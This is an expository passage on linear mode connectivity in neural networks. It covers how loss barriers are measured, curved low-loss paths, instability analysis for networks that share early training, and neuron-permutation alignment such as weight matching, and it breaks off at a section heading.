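# Linear mode connectivity, and why SGD may not follow a low-loss straight path between neural network minima

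## Straight paths between trained networks and how a barrier is measured

Two trained neural networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. The loss measures how badly a network performs its task. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, does not necessarily follow this line. It can start at one end and still cross a high-loss region on its way to the other.

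### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers in its computation. There may be thousands or billions of them, and listed in order they form a vector θ, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss L(θ) averages a penalty over a set of examples. For networks that sort images into classes, the usual penalty is cross-entropy, which grows as the probability the network assigns to the correct class falls. With ten classes, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3, a useful reference point for the numbers below. The loss surface is the loss as a function of all the weights.

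SGD draws a random batch of training examples, computes the gradient g of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Because a batch is a sample, g is a noisy estimate of the gradient on the full training set. Two runs with different batches therefore visit different sequences of weights, called trajectories. Many runs also use momentum, where the optimizer keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, m ← βm + g, and steps along m instead of g. The optimizer's state then includes m, so each step depends on past gradients as well as the current weights. Researchers call the weights where a run settles a minimum, or solution, even if they are not an exact mathematical minimum.

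The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the loss surface curves around a point. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature in one direction, and the largest is called the sharpness. Moving a distance d away from a minimum in a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λd²/2, so the loss rises steeply where the eigenvalue is large and barely changes where it is near zero.

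### The barrier

Let θA and θB be the weights of two networks with the same architecture. The straight path between them is the set of points (1−α)θA + αθB for α from 0 to 1. Every point on it is a complete network, whose weights are weighted averages of the two originals. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this path exceeds the linear interpolation of the two endpoint losses:

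B(θA, θB) = max over α of { L((1−α)θA + αθB) − [(1−α)L(θA) + αL(θB)] }

The difference is zero at both ends of the path, so the barrier cannot be negative. *REPAIR* (2022), a method for repairing interpolated networks, uses this form. Linear mode connectivity means that there is no significant barrier.

Another common version subtracts the mean of the two endpoint values. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the mean error rate of the endpoints from the highest error rate on the path. *BUMP* (2026) does the same with the loss, for endpoints of roughly equal loss. The two versions agree when the endpoint losses are equal, and can differ by up to half the gap when they are not. In the mean version, unequal endpoints always produce a positive barrier, even if no point on the path is worse than the worse endpoint, because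 that endpoint is itself above the mean.

Measured barriers are rarely exactly zero, so deciding whether two networks are linearly connected also means setting a tolerance. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) requires only that the barrier be "nearly zero". Frankle and colleagues count a rise in error of less than two percentage points as no barrier. They chose this threshold to allow for noise and to match the small rises that earlier work had found on curved paths.

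### An example with two weights

The loss L(u,v) = (uv − 1)² belongs to about the smallest network possible, which multiplies its input by u and then by v and should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. Its minima are all the points with uv = 1, a hyperbola with two separate branches. Between two minima (a, 1/a) and (b, 1/b), the product uv at position α on the straight path is

1 + α(1−α)(a−b)²/(ab)

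The departure from 1 is largest halfway along, which gives a barrier of [(a−b)²/(4ab)]².

The barrier between (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909) is about 0.000005. It is this small because the midpoint of the straight path lies only about 0.0016 from the hyperbola. At any minimum of this loss, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 along the hyperbola and 2(u² + v²) across it. The second eigenvalue is about 4 here, so the loss at the midpoint is about 4 × 0.0016²/2, or 0.000005.

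The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) lie further apart on the same branch. Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), where uv = 1.5625, and the barrier is 0.316. The curve v = 1/u still joins them at zero loss, so the two solutions have curved mode connectivity but not linear mode connectivity.

The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches. Any continuous path between them takes u from 1 to −1, so it must cross u = 0, where the loss is 1. Every such path, straight or curved, therefore has a barrier of at least 1.

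Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, extend this example to larger networks. Doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged, and many real networks can be rescaled in the same way across neighbouring layers. This rescaling gives explicit zero-loss curves, such as (2·4⁻ᵗ, 0.5·4ᵗ) for the second pair above. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of networks, some pairs of minima in the same connected piece have an arbitrarily large barrier on the straight line between them. In the example, the barrier between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is about 600. Such pairs need very unbalanced weights, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima, which would explain why straight low-loss paths are found in practice.

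The absence of a barrier is also a weaker condition than convexity. A loss is convex on a region if, along the segment between any two points there, it never rises above the linear interpolation of its endpoint values. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) treats the lack of a barrier as a sign of "a certain degree of flatness or even convexity". The example supports only flatness. Every region around (1, 1), however small, contains points where uv is slightly above 1, and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at those points. The loss is therefore not convex on any such region, although the barrier to (1.1, 0.909) is negligible.

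A small barrier does not imply that the loss falls steadily along the line, or vice versa. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loss is (1 − α²)², which falls steadily from 1 to 0. It falls slowly at first, so it stays above the interpolated value and the barrier is 0.13 (or 0.5 in the mean version). From (0.8, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.2), the barrier is zero, but the loss drops from 0.13 to 0 and then climbs to 0.19. The barrier alone therefore does not show whether an optimizer could move downhill all the way along a line. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) points out a related shortcoming: some of its interpolated networks have lower loss than both endpoints, and a measure that cannot go below zero does not register the improvement.

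### Choices that change the verdict

*Training or test data.* The loss surface depends on the examples, so a path can have low loss on one dataset and high loss on another. For small image classifiers, Frankle and colleagues found almost the same barriers on training and test images. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the training barriers were slightly higher. Pairs of Inception-v3 networks that shared part of their training passed the two-point test on test images but failed it on training images at every starting point tried. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) treats the low-loss regions as nested, so weights with low loss on a full dataset should also have low loss on any part of it, but low loss on a part doesn't guarantee low loss on the rest. When the loss is an average over examples, the first claim is only approximate, because the average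 loss on half of the examples can be up to twice the overall average.

A barrier can be measured in loss or in error. Error counts only whether the top answer is right, while cross-entropy loss also depends on confidence. Because the loss barrier has no upper limit, *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) instead uses an accuracy barrier scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the interpolated network does no better than guessing. The two measures can give different results for the same path. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reports a path on which accuracy was nearly constant while the loss rose between the networks that defined it. The networks in between were overconfident, giving probabilities close to 1 to some wrong answers, and rescaling their confidence flattened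 the test loss.

Nobody can evaluate every α, so the reported barrier is the highest value on a grid, which can only underestimate the true one. For (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), a grid of α = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 gives 0.25 instead of 0.316. The 30 evenly spaced values that Frankle and colleagues used would underestimate this barrier by less than 0.001. The loss is smooth here, and the error could be larger for a narrow peak. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a network of only 136 weights in which the points of a computed path had low loss but the points interpolated between them had much higher loss, because the valley curved so sharply.

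Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each hidden unit by its mean and standard deviation. At test time the network uses stored values of these statistics, and averaging the stored values of two endpoints does not give the right values for a network between them. Suppose a first-layer unit has variance 1 before normalization in both networks, but the two signals are uncorrelated. Averaging the weights gives a unit with variance 1/2, so dividing by the averaged standard deviation of 1 leaves its signal too weak for the next layer. Garipov and colleagues therefore recomputed the statistics with an extra pass over the data for every network on a path. Without that pass, part of a measured barrier may come from incorrect statistics rather than from the weights.

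### Curved low-loss paths

Before 2018 the high loss on straight lines between separately trained networks suggested that each solution sat in its own isolated valley. Two groups then found curved paths independently. Garipov and colleagues fixed the endpoints and placed one adjustable set of weights w between them, on a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1−t)²θA + 2t(1−t)w + t²θB

Their algorithm repeatedly picks a random t between 0 and 1, computes the loss gradient at φ(t), and uses it to adjust w until the average loss along the curve is low. For VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the straight path peaked at a training loss of 2.57 and a test error of 90%, the error rate of random guessing. On the Bezier curve, the peaks were 0.04 and 7.01%, no worse than at the endpoints. The curve was about 1.5 times as long as the straight line.

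Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. Their algorithm, AutoNEB, comes from molecular physics. It starts with a chain of networks along the straight line, moves each one downhill at right angles to the chain, keeps them spread out, and inserts new ones where the loss between neighbours rises too much. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the endpoints and 0.032 at the highest point of the path. For ResNet-56 on the harder CIFAR-100, the corresponding losses were 0.043 and 0.298, so "no barriers" fits the easier dataset better. Both methods are given the far endpoint from the start and adjust the whole path at once. SGD has neither advantage, and it is also affected by changes in sharpness along such a curve.

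Later work has cast doubt on the reliability of both methods. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) noticed that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights and end up close together. When they connected two VGG-16 networks with different seeds, the training loss on the curve exceeded 1.15. In four runs of AutoNEB, the peak loss ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The shared seed weakens the claim that the endpoints in the 2018 result were independent, but the result is not trivial, because the straight line between those endpoints reached 90% error. Draxler and colleagues had warned that AutoNEB can get stuck, and they replaced bad paths with detours through other minima.

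Tian and colleagues' algorithm moves one group of layers at a time. It shifts the weights slightly towards the destination, rescales them to restore their variance, trains briefly until the loss is low again, and repeats. Ten or more runs with different pairs of networks gave consistent paths, and with extra tuning one ResNet-18 path on CIFAR-10 stayed below a training loss of 0.006. Test loss still rose along the ResNet-18 paths. The paths are better evidence than the 2018 curves that regions of low training loss connect independently trained classifiers, but they provide little evidence of how well the networks along them generalize.

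*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) adapted the layer-wise method to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and to NanoCLIP, a contrastive model that learns to match images with captions. On NanoCLIP, the training loss along the path stayed at or below 0.09, while AutoNEB's path reached 6.69. Testing twenty extra points between each pair of neighbouring networks raised the maximum loss by less than 5.3%, so the original test points had not missed a large peak. The training loss along the diffusion path stayed below 0.04, but the networks on that path generally produced worse images than the endpoints.

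In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the same contrast between straight and curved paths for the language model GPT-2. They trained copies with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. Straight-line interpolation met a substantial barrier, but low-loss paths connected networks trained with the same optimizer and networks trained with different ones. They also constructed a narrow two-layer network in which the two optimizers reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects, much like (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight example.

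## Networks that share the start of training

Low-loss curves connect many separately trained networks, but low-loss straight lines usually require an extra condition. Yao and colleagues describe two common conditions. Either the networks share an early part of their training, or a researcher has reordered the neurons of one network to match the other. The first condition requires no change to the finished networks, and researchers study it by copying a partly trained network and training the copies separately.

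### Instability analysis

Frankle and colleagues introduced the standard version of this experiment, which they call instability analysis:

1. Train a network from random initial weights for k steps. Step k is the splitting step.
2. Make two copies of this parent network. The copies are siblings.
3. Train both siblings to the end, each with its own random batch order and its own data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts and flips).
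4. Measure the error along the straight path between the finished siblings.
5. Repeat with other values of k to find the earliest one at which the barrier vanishes.

The siblings have the same architecture, training settings and weights at step k, so any barrier between them comes from the random choices made afterwards. If the siblings pass the two-point test, Frankle and colleagues call the network stable at step k. They average each value over nine pairs, three from each of three initializations.

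When k is 0, the siblings share only their initial weights. LeNet, a small network with 266,000 weights trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, was already stable at this point, and its error rose by less than one percentage point along the path. The error of every larger image classifier rose to the level of random guessing. As k increased, the barrier shrank, and every network became stable well before the end of training.

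| Network and data | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | step 0 | step 0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and these values refer to test error. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later.

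A later split also leaves the siblings less time to move apart, which could by itself explain the lower barriers. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 siblings for the full number of steps after the split, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. So for these two networks, the first few thousand steps changed the parent in a way that made the siblings easier to connect.

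### The link to pruned subnetworks

Frankle and colleagues used the test to study a puzzle about pruning, the removal of weights from a network. In 2019, Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. To find such a subnetwork, they used iterative magnitude pruning, which trains the full network, removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, resets the remaining weights to their initial values, and repeats.

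This worked for LeNet but not for larger networks with standard settings. The pruned ResNet-20 was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network, and the pruned VGG-16 was 2.8 points less accurate. The subnetworks that fell short were also unstable, meaning that two copies trained with different batches ended up with a high barrier between them.

Resetting the remaining weights to their values at a later step k, instead of step 0, solved both problems at about the same value of k. For ResNet-20, this held from about half of the weights remaining down to 13%. This match does not show that stability causes the higher accuracy. Randomly pruned LeNet subnetworks had almost no barrier between siblings but were still less accurate than the full network.

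### How small a change produces a barrier

In instability analysis, the result depends on both the parent's state at the split and the different random batches that the siblings receive at every later step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated these two influences in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, and added a small vector to the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained on identical batches with identical augmentation, so any difference at the end grew from that single change.

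Some changes to the copy's weights followed the gradient of one extra batch, as if the copy had taken another training step. Others added Gaussian noise to the weights in every layer. The size of each change was measured relative to the scale of the random initial weights.

Kwok and colleagues found that for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% at initialization, or even a change to a single weight, produced a large barrier by the end of training. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the initialization scale, still produced a barrier.

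Stability therefore seems to be a tolerance to disturbance that grows gradually throughout training. The splitting steps in the table mark roughly when the network can tolerate the ordinary differences between random batches. A stronger disturbance after that point can still lead to a barrier. The direction of the disturbance also matters more as training goes on. At initialization, both gradient changes and Gaussian noise led to high barriers, but later the network tolerated Gaussian noise better than gradient changes. A test based on batch order may therefore be a poor guide to how a network responds to other kinds of disturbance.

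Two results suggest that copies separated by a barrier have learned different functions, rather than the same function with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered one copy's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, and the barriers did not shrink. This test is not conclusive, because the matching algorithm may not find the best order. But pairs with higher barriers also differed more in their internal activations, under a measure that ignores the order of the neurons.

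### Barrier and distance in weight space

A simple model predicts how fast two such copies should separate. Let δ be the difference between their weights. If both copies train on the same batches with plain gradient steps, and the Hessian H is constant in the region around them, each step changes the difference to

δ ← (I − ηH)δ

After n steps, the component of δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its initial value. It grows exponentially if λ is negative or greater than 2/η. Kwok and colleagues observed no exponential growth in the distance between the copies or in the barrier, so this constant-curvature model does not describe the training they measured. The extreme sensitivity at initialization is in where the copies end up, and does not mean that they separate exponentially.

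For ResNet-20, the barrier had a strong log-linear relationship with the final distance between the copies, meaning that the two fall close to a straight line when one is plotted on a logarithmic scale. For language models adapted to a new task, the barrier and the distance had little or no correlation.

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) reports that the angle between two networks' weight vectors does not always predict the barrier between them. Some pairs of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, had almost no barrier even though their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. Some deep ResNet and VGG pairs had a barrier despite a small angle.

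The distance between two siblings gives only an upper limit on the barrier between them. If they are a distance D apart, the loss is smooth, and its second derivative along the straight path never falls below −c, basic calculus shows that the barrier is at most cD²/8. Siblings that are very close together therefore cannot have a high barrier unless the loss curves sharply downward between them. The limit is loose when D is large, so distant siblings may have a high barrier or none.

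### Architecture

In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled study of what affects the barrier. Each pair of networks shared only the initial weights, which is the hardest case, and most experiments used MNIST. The team began with logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. Its loss is convex, so no two solutions can have a loss barrier between them. They then added one component at a time.

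Adding layers without a nonlinearity did little to raise the barrier under SGD. At a learning rate of 0.01, the barrier for an eight-layer linear network was 0.06 percentage points of test error. With ReLU, the nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, barriers grew with depth, though a network with a single hidden layer remained connected.

Unlike in an MLP, each hidden unit in a convolutional network takes input from only a small patch of the image, and all patches share the same weights. When Altıntaş and colleagues restricted each unit to a patch, the siblings stayed connected. When they also made the patches share weights, barriers appeared. A model with one attention layer, the main component of language models, also had barriers, but they disappeared at a learning rate of 0.001.

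Other experiments also support the effect of depth. Hepburn and colleagues found higher barriers for deeper ResNets under the same training conditions, and Kwok and colleagues found that a wide, shallow ResNet tolerated changes best among the variants they tried. The evidence on weight sharing is more limited because it comes from very small networks in one study.

### Learning rate, warm-up and batch size

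Networks that share the start of training are more likely to be linearly connected when the learning rate is lower. In the pruning experiments of Frankle and colleagues, the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks that were unstable at step 0 became stable when the learning rate was 0.01 instead of 0.1. But the lower rate also reduced the accuracy of the full ResNet-20 from 91.7% to 88.8%.

Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, can have a similar effect with a smaller loss of accuracy. With a long warm-up, VGG-16 kept the higher learning rate and reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 93.7% without warm-up, and its pruned subnetwork was stable from step 0. When Kwok and colleagues lengthened the warm-up for ResNet-20 from 2% to 20% of training, the network tolerated larger changes. Combining the long warm-up with a wide, shallow architecture increased this tolerance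 further, but changes at initialization still led to barriers.

The evidence on batch size is less consistent. Kwok and colleagues and Hepburn and colleagues both found that larger batches reduced barriers, while a 2023 study by Altıntaş and colleagues reported no significant effect. Many of the networks in that study were already connected, so their barriers had little room to fall. In one of the study's less stable settings, a two-layer linear network at a high learning rate, the barrier was 0.11 percentage points with batches of 30,000 and 1.30 points with batches of 1,024.

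Hepburn and colleagues explain the effects of learning rate and batch size with an existing formula for the scale of the noise in SGD:

g = η(N/B − 1)

Here N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. With 25,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.001, g is 0.78 for batches of 32 and 0.023 for batches of 1,024. With less noise, the siblings receive more similar updates, so they are more likely to stay close.

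### Optimizer

Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight to the recent size of its gradients, produced higher barriers than SGD in the 2023 study. The difference was clearest in an eight-layer linear network. Siblings trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 were connected, but with Adam at 0.001 the barrier was 74 percentage points of test error.

The learning rate also has a large effect. For a four-layer linear network trained with Adam, lowering the rate from 0.005 to 0.001 reduced the barrier from 48 points to 0.07. For the network with one hidden ReLU layer, Adam at the high rate gave a barrier of 2.9 points, and ten epochs of warm-up reduced it to 0.2. Kwok and colleagues also found that Adam made ResNets less stable. But siblings trained with Adam can still be connected. Frankle and colleagues used it to train LeNet, the only network in their study that was stable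 from step 0.

There is much less evidence about newer optimizers. Zhang and colleagues measured loss barriers on straight paths between GPT-2 models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and between models trained with Muon. On enwik8, a dataset of Wikipedia text, the average barrier was 0.26 for AdamW and 0.18 for Muon. On four other datasets, the two averages differed by 0.05 or less. These models were trained independently and then aligned, so the results do not show whether Muon makes siblings easier to connect.

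### Difficulty of the dataset

Altıntaş and colleagues trained MLPs on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They divided each barrier by the average test accuracy of the two endpoints, because accuracy is lower on the harder datasets and the same rise in error is then a larger relative loss. The adjusted barrier was larger on the harder datasets, and so was the gap between training and test barriers.

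This is consistent with Frankle and colleagues having to split networks later in training on ImageNet. But their ImageNet experiments also used different networks and training schedules, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the effect of difficulty.

### Pretraining

Many networks are first trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then trained further on a specific task (fine-tuning). Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share all of their pretraining, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a low-loss straight path connects them.

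Pretraining did help image models. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, then did the reverse. In both cases, the networks were generally stable under larger changes than networks trained from random weights, especially when fine-tuning began from the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse, so the choice of tasks also matters.

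More pretraining did not always lower the barriers between fine-tuned language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On QNLI and RTE, two tasks about the relationship between pieces of text, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. They saw a similar decline in stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with billions of weights, on mathematical word problems. They suggest that long pretraining fits a model too closely to its original data and makes it brittle during fine-tuning, but they did not test this directly. Other researchers have found barriers between fine-tuned language models that differed only in ordinary training noise.

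### Different training data for each sibling

Copies of a network may also train on different data, for example when two organizations adapt the same model to their own records. Hepburn and colleagues copied randomly initialized networks, split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into random halves, and trained one copy on each half. With batches of 32, only MLPs with one hidden layer remained connected, and their accuracy dropped by up to 5% along the straight path between the copies. Deeper MLPs, VGGs and ResNets had barriers or large drops in accuracy. Larger batches or lower learning rates reduced the barriers, and many pairs became connected.

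Hepburn and colleagues attribute these barriers to a difference in content between the halves, since they kept the order of the labels the same for both copies. The experiment cannot fully separate that cause from ordinary batch noise, because every batch contained different images for each copy, even though random halves of a dataset have similar content overall. The noise formula doesn't separate the two causes either. If each copy used its whole half as a single batch, g would be zero, but the two copies would still follow different gradients.

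Their experiment with unequal labels gives a cleaner comparison. One copy was trained on 20% of the images from five classes and 80% of the images from the other five, and the second copy was trained on the rest. ResNets trained on these unequal halves were not connected, although ResNets trained on balanced halves under the same conditions were. MLPs and the shallowest VGG remained connected, but deeper VGGs did not.

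A third experiment used BigEarthNet, a set of satellite images that record each scene at several wavelengths of light. VGG-like siblings trained on different wavelengths had small or near-zero loss barriers between them, but accuracy fell by up to 15% along the straight path from one to the other. The drop was larger when the wavelengths were further apart.

A flat test loss can also be misleading when the endpoints have overfitted, fitting their training images much better than new ones. For MLPs with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, the test loss showed no barrier between the siblings, although accuracy fell by about 16%. In a related comparison of networks with different initial weights, the path had a clear barrier on the training data but only a flat stretch on the test data, because the endpoints' test loss was already so high that it hid the peak.

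Input scaling can also affect whether siblings are connected. MLP siblings trained on pixel values centred around zero were connected, but those trained on values between 0 and 1 had a loss barrier between them. Adding batch normalization removed this barrier.

### Late splits and similar predictions

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) report preliminary sibling experiments from November 2026. They trained MLPs and convolutional networks on MNIST with Adam, copied them at various epochs, and trained the copies to epoch 500 with different batch orders. Siblings started with the same weights and the same Adam running averages of past gradients. Most of the 31 sibling pairs had low loss along the straight path between them, while independently trained pairs had much higher barriers.

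Lanzillotta and Hofmann count a pair as connected if the barrier is less than ten times the average loss of the endpoints. This limit is strict because the endpoint losses are tiny. For the main MLP, it is 0.0005 or less, whereas the loss after the first one or two epochs is still about 0.02 to 0.03. The timing of the splits limits the evidence more than this threshold does. The MLPs made errors on only about 0.1% of the training images by epoch 40 or 50, so splits at epoch 100 or later do not test the early period in which connectivity seems to be decided. They show that networks can stay connected through hundreds of further epochs, but also that even a late split does not leave every pair connected.

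Networks along a low-loss path can make different predictions. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that the networks' outputs on test images changed visibly along the path, while loss and error stayed stable.

Siblings still tend to resemble each other more than independently trained networks do. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models that predict text one character at a time and split them at different points. They measured disagreement as the amount by which combining the siblings' predictions lowered the loss below the individual models' average. If all siblings agree, combining them brings no improvement. Siblings that split later disagreed less, and the decline followed a power law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured predictions rather than barriers, so their result does not show that the language models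 were linearly connected.

This similarity is a disadvantage for ensembles, which combine several networks so that their errors partly cancel out. Hepburn and colleagues compared ensembles of ResNets from a connected straight path with ensembles of ResNets trained from different initial weights. The connected networks gave the same wrong answer about twice as often. Averaging their predictions gave 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% for the independently trained networks.

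### What a shared start guarantees

At the split, siblings have equal weights, so each neuron in one corresponds to the same neuron in the other, and the barrier is zero. If both then take only a few small steps, they remain close together, and the barrier stays low because it is at most cD²/8. There is no comparable guarantee after a long period of separate training. The splitting steps reported by Frankle and colleagues are averages over a few pairs, so a pair that splits later than the reported step may still not be connected.

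*AlphaWiSE* (2026) combines the weights of two networks that learn from a sequence of datasets, and it distinguishes two kinds of compatibility. Networks are structurally compatible if their weights have matching names and shapes, which is all that averaging requires. They are trajectory-compatible if there is no barrier between them. Both networks in *AlphaWiSE* come from the same checkpoint, but the paper warns that there may still be a barrier between them, so this has to be measured.

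*Task Vector Descent* (2026) uses the result of Frankle and colleagues as a reason to merge language models during repeated fine-tuning. This is reasonable to try because the models share a checkpoint. But that result comes from image classifiers trained on a single dataset, and the experiments with BERT and OLMo show that a long shared training history can leave a language model more sensitive to small changes.

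## Networks trained from different starts

Two networks that start from different random weights may reach nearly the same accuracy and make similar predictions, yet the straight path between them usually crosses a high barrier. This is partly because interpolation averages weights position by position, while networks with different starts have similar neurons in different positions.

### Two neurons in a different order

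A tiny network shows the effect. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value:

relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons computes |x| when its incoming weights are (1, −1) and its outgoing weights are (1, 1). Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two versions, the incoming weights are (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. At a fraction α of the way along the straight path, the output is |1 − 2α| · |x|. If the target is |x| and the loss is mean squared error, the barrier equals the mean of x². Swapping the neurons back makes the endpoints identical and removes the barrier.

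Every hidden layer of an ordinary network has the same freedom. Suppose a layer has incoming weights W and biases b, and the next layer has weights V. For any permutation matrix P, which reorders the layer's neurons, the network with PW, Pb and VPᵀ computes the same function, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orders, so three hidden layers of 512 neurons give about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent sets of weights. Random initialization makes these equally likely, so two runs have practically no chance of ending up with the same order.

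Neuron order can matter for curved paths too. Zhao and colleagues studied linear networks with invertible weight matrices, where the minima fall into separate pieces according to the signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two neurons flips a sign and moves the network to another piece. They proved that any two minima of such a network are connected by a zero-loss path after a suitable permutation of neurons, though the path need not be straight.

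### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that differences in neuron order account for essentially the whole barrier. Their informal version states that most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The formal version applies only to networks with enough neurons per layer. They left out rescaling, another symmetry of ReLU networks, because SGD tends to balance the sizes of the weights by itself but is equally likely to produce any neuron order.

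Sharma, Kwok and colleagues point out in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the formal version is also stronger than the informal one. It requires each network A to have a single reordering q that removes its barrier to every other member of the set, with those members left unchanged. Suppose the set also contains every reordering of its members. Then q(B) is in the set whenever B is, so q(A) has no barrier to q(B). Undoing q in both networks leaves the barrier unchanged, so A has no barrier to B either. Taken literally, the formal conjecture would therefore make reordering unnecessary for sufficiently wide networks.

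Entezari and colleagues could not practically test the conjecture directly on large networks. Even with one hidden layer, trying every order of the neurons was feasible only up to 16 neurons, which already have 2 × 10¹³ orders. Instead, they trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between independently trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of a single network. Both sets of barriers changed in much the same way with width and depth. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the barriers could look alike even if no reordering connected the independently trained networks.

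They also searched for good orders with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and keeps the improvements. For pairs of MLPs on MNIST, the search removed the barrier at every width with one hidden layer, and at a width of 1,024 with two or four layers. It brought no significant improvement in deeper networks or when aligning five networks at once.

### Weight matching

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) replaced the random search with a much faster method called weight matching. It searches for the reordering π of network B that minimizes ‖θA − π(θB)‖², the squared distance between the two networks' weights. Reordering does not change the length of θB, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product θA · π(θB).

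With one hidden layer, matching the neurons is an assignment problem, in which each neuron in A is paired with a different neuron in B so that the total score is as large as possible. The score for pairing neuron i of A with neuron j of B is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. In the two-neuron example, each pair of neurons in the same position scores 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0, while each pair of true counterparts scores 2. The total is 0 for the original order and 4 for the swapped order, so the method swaps them. The Hungarian algorithm solves such problems exactly in a reasonable time, even for large layers.

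Deeper networks are harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that matching all layers together is NP-hard once there are two or more hidden layers, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. Their algorithm handles one layer at a time:

1. Start with the neurons of B in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
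3. Score every pair of neurons in that layer from their incoming and outgoing weights, and solve the assignment problem.
4. Do the same for the remaining layers, in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

A step never lowers the total score, so the algorithm always stops, but it may not find the best order. It needs no training data and took 33 seconds for ResNet-50.

Another approach, activation matching, runs both networks on the same examples and pairs neurons that respond similarly. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that this is also an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm can solve. Each layer can be matched separately here, because reordering a layer does not change what the neurons in the next one compute. Neither method directly minimizes the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried using gradient steps to find an order that lowers the loss at the midpoint,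 which gave the best results but took far more computation.

### Variance collapse and its repair

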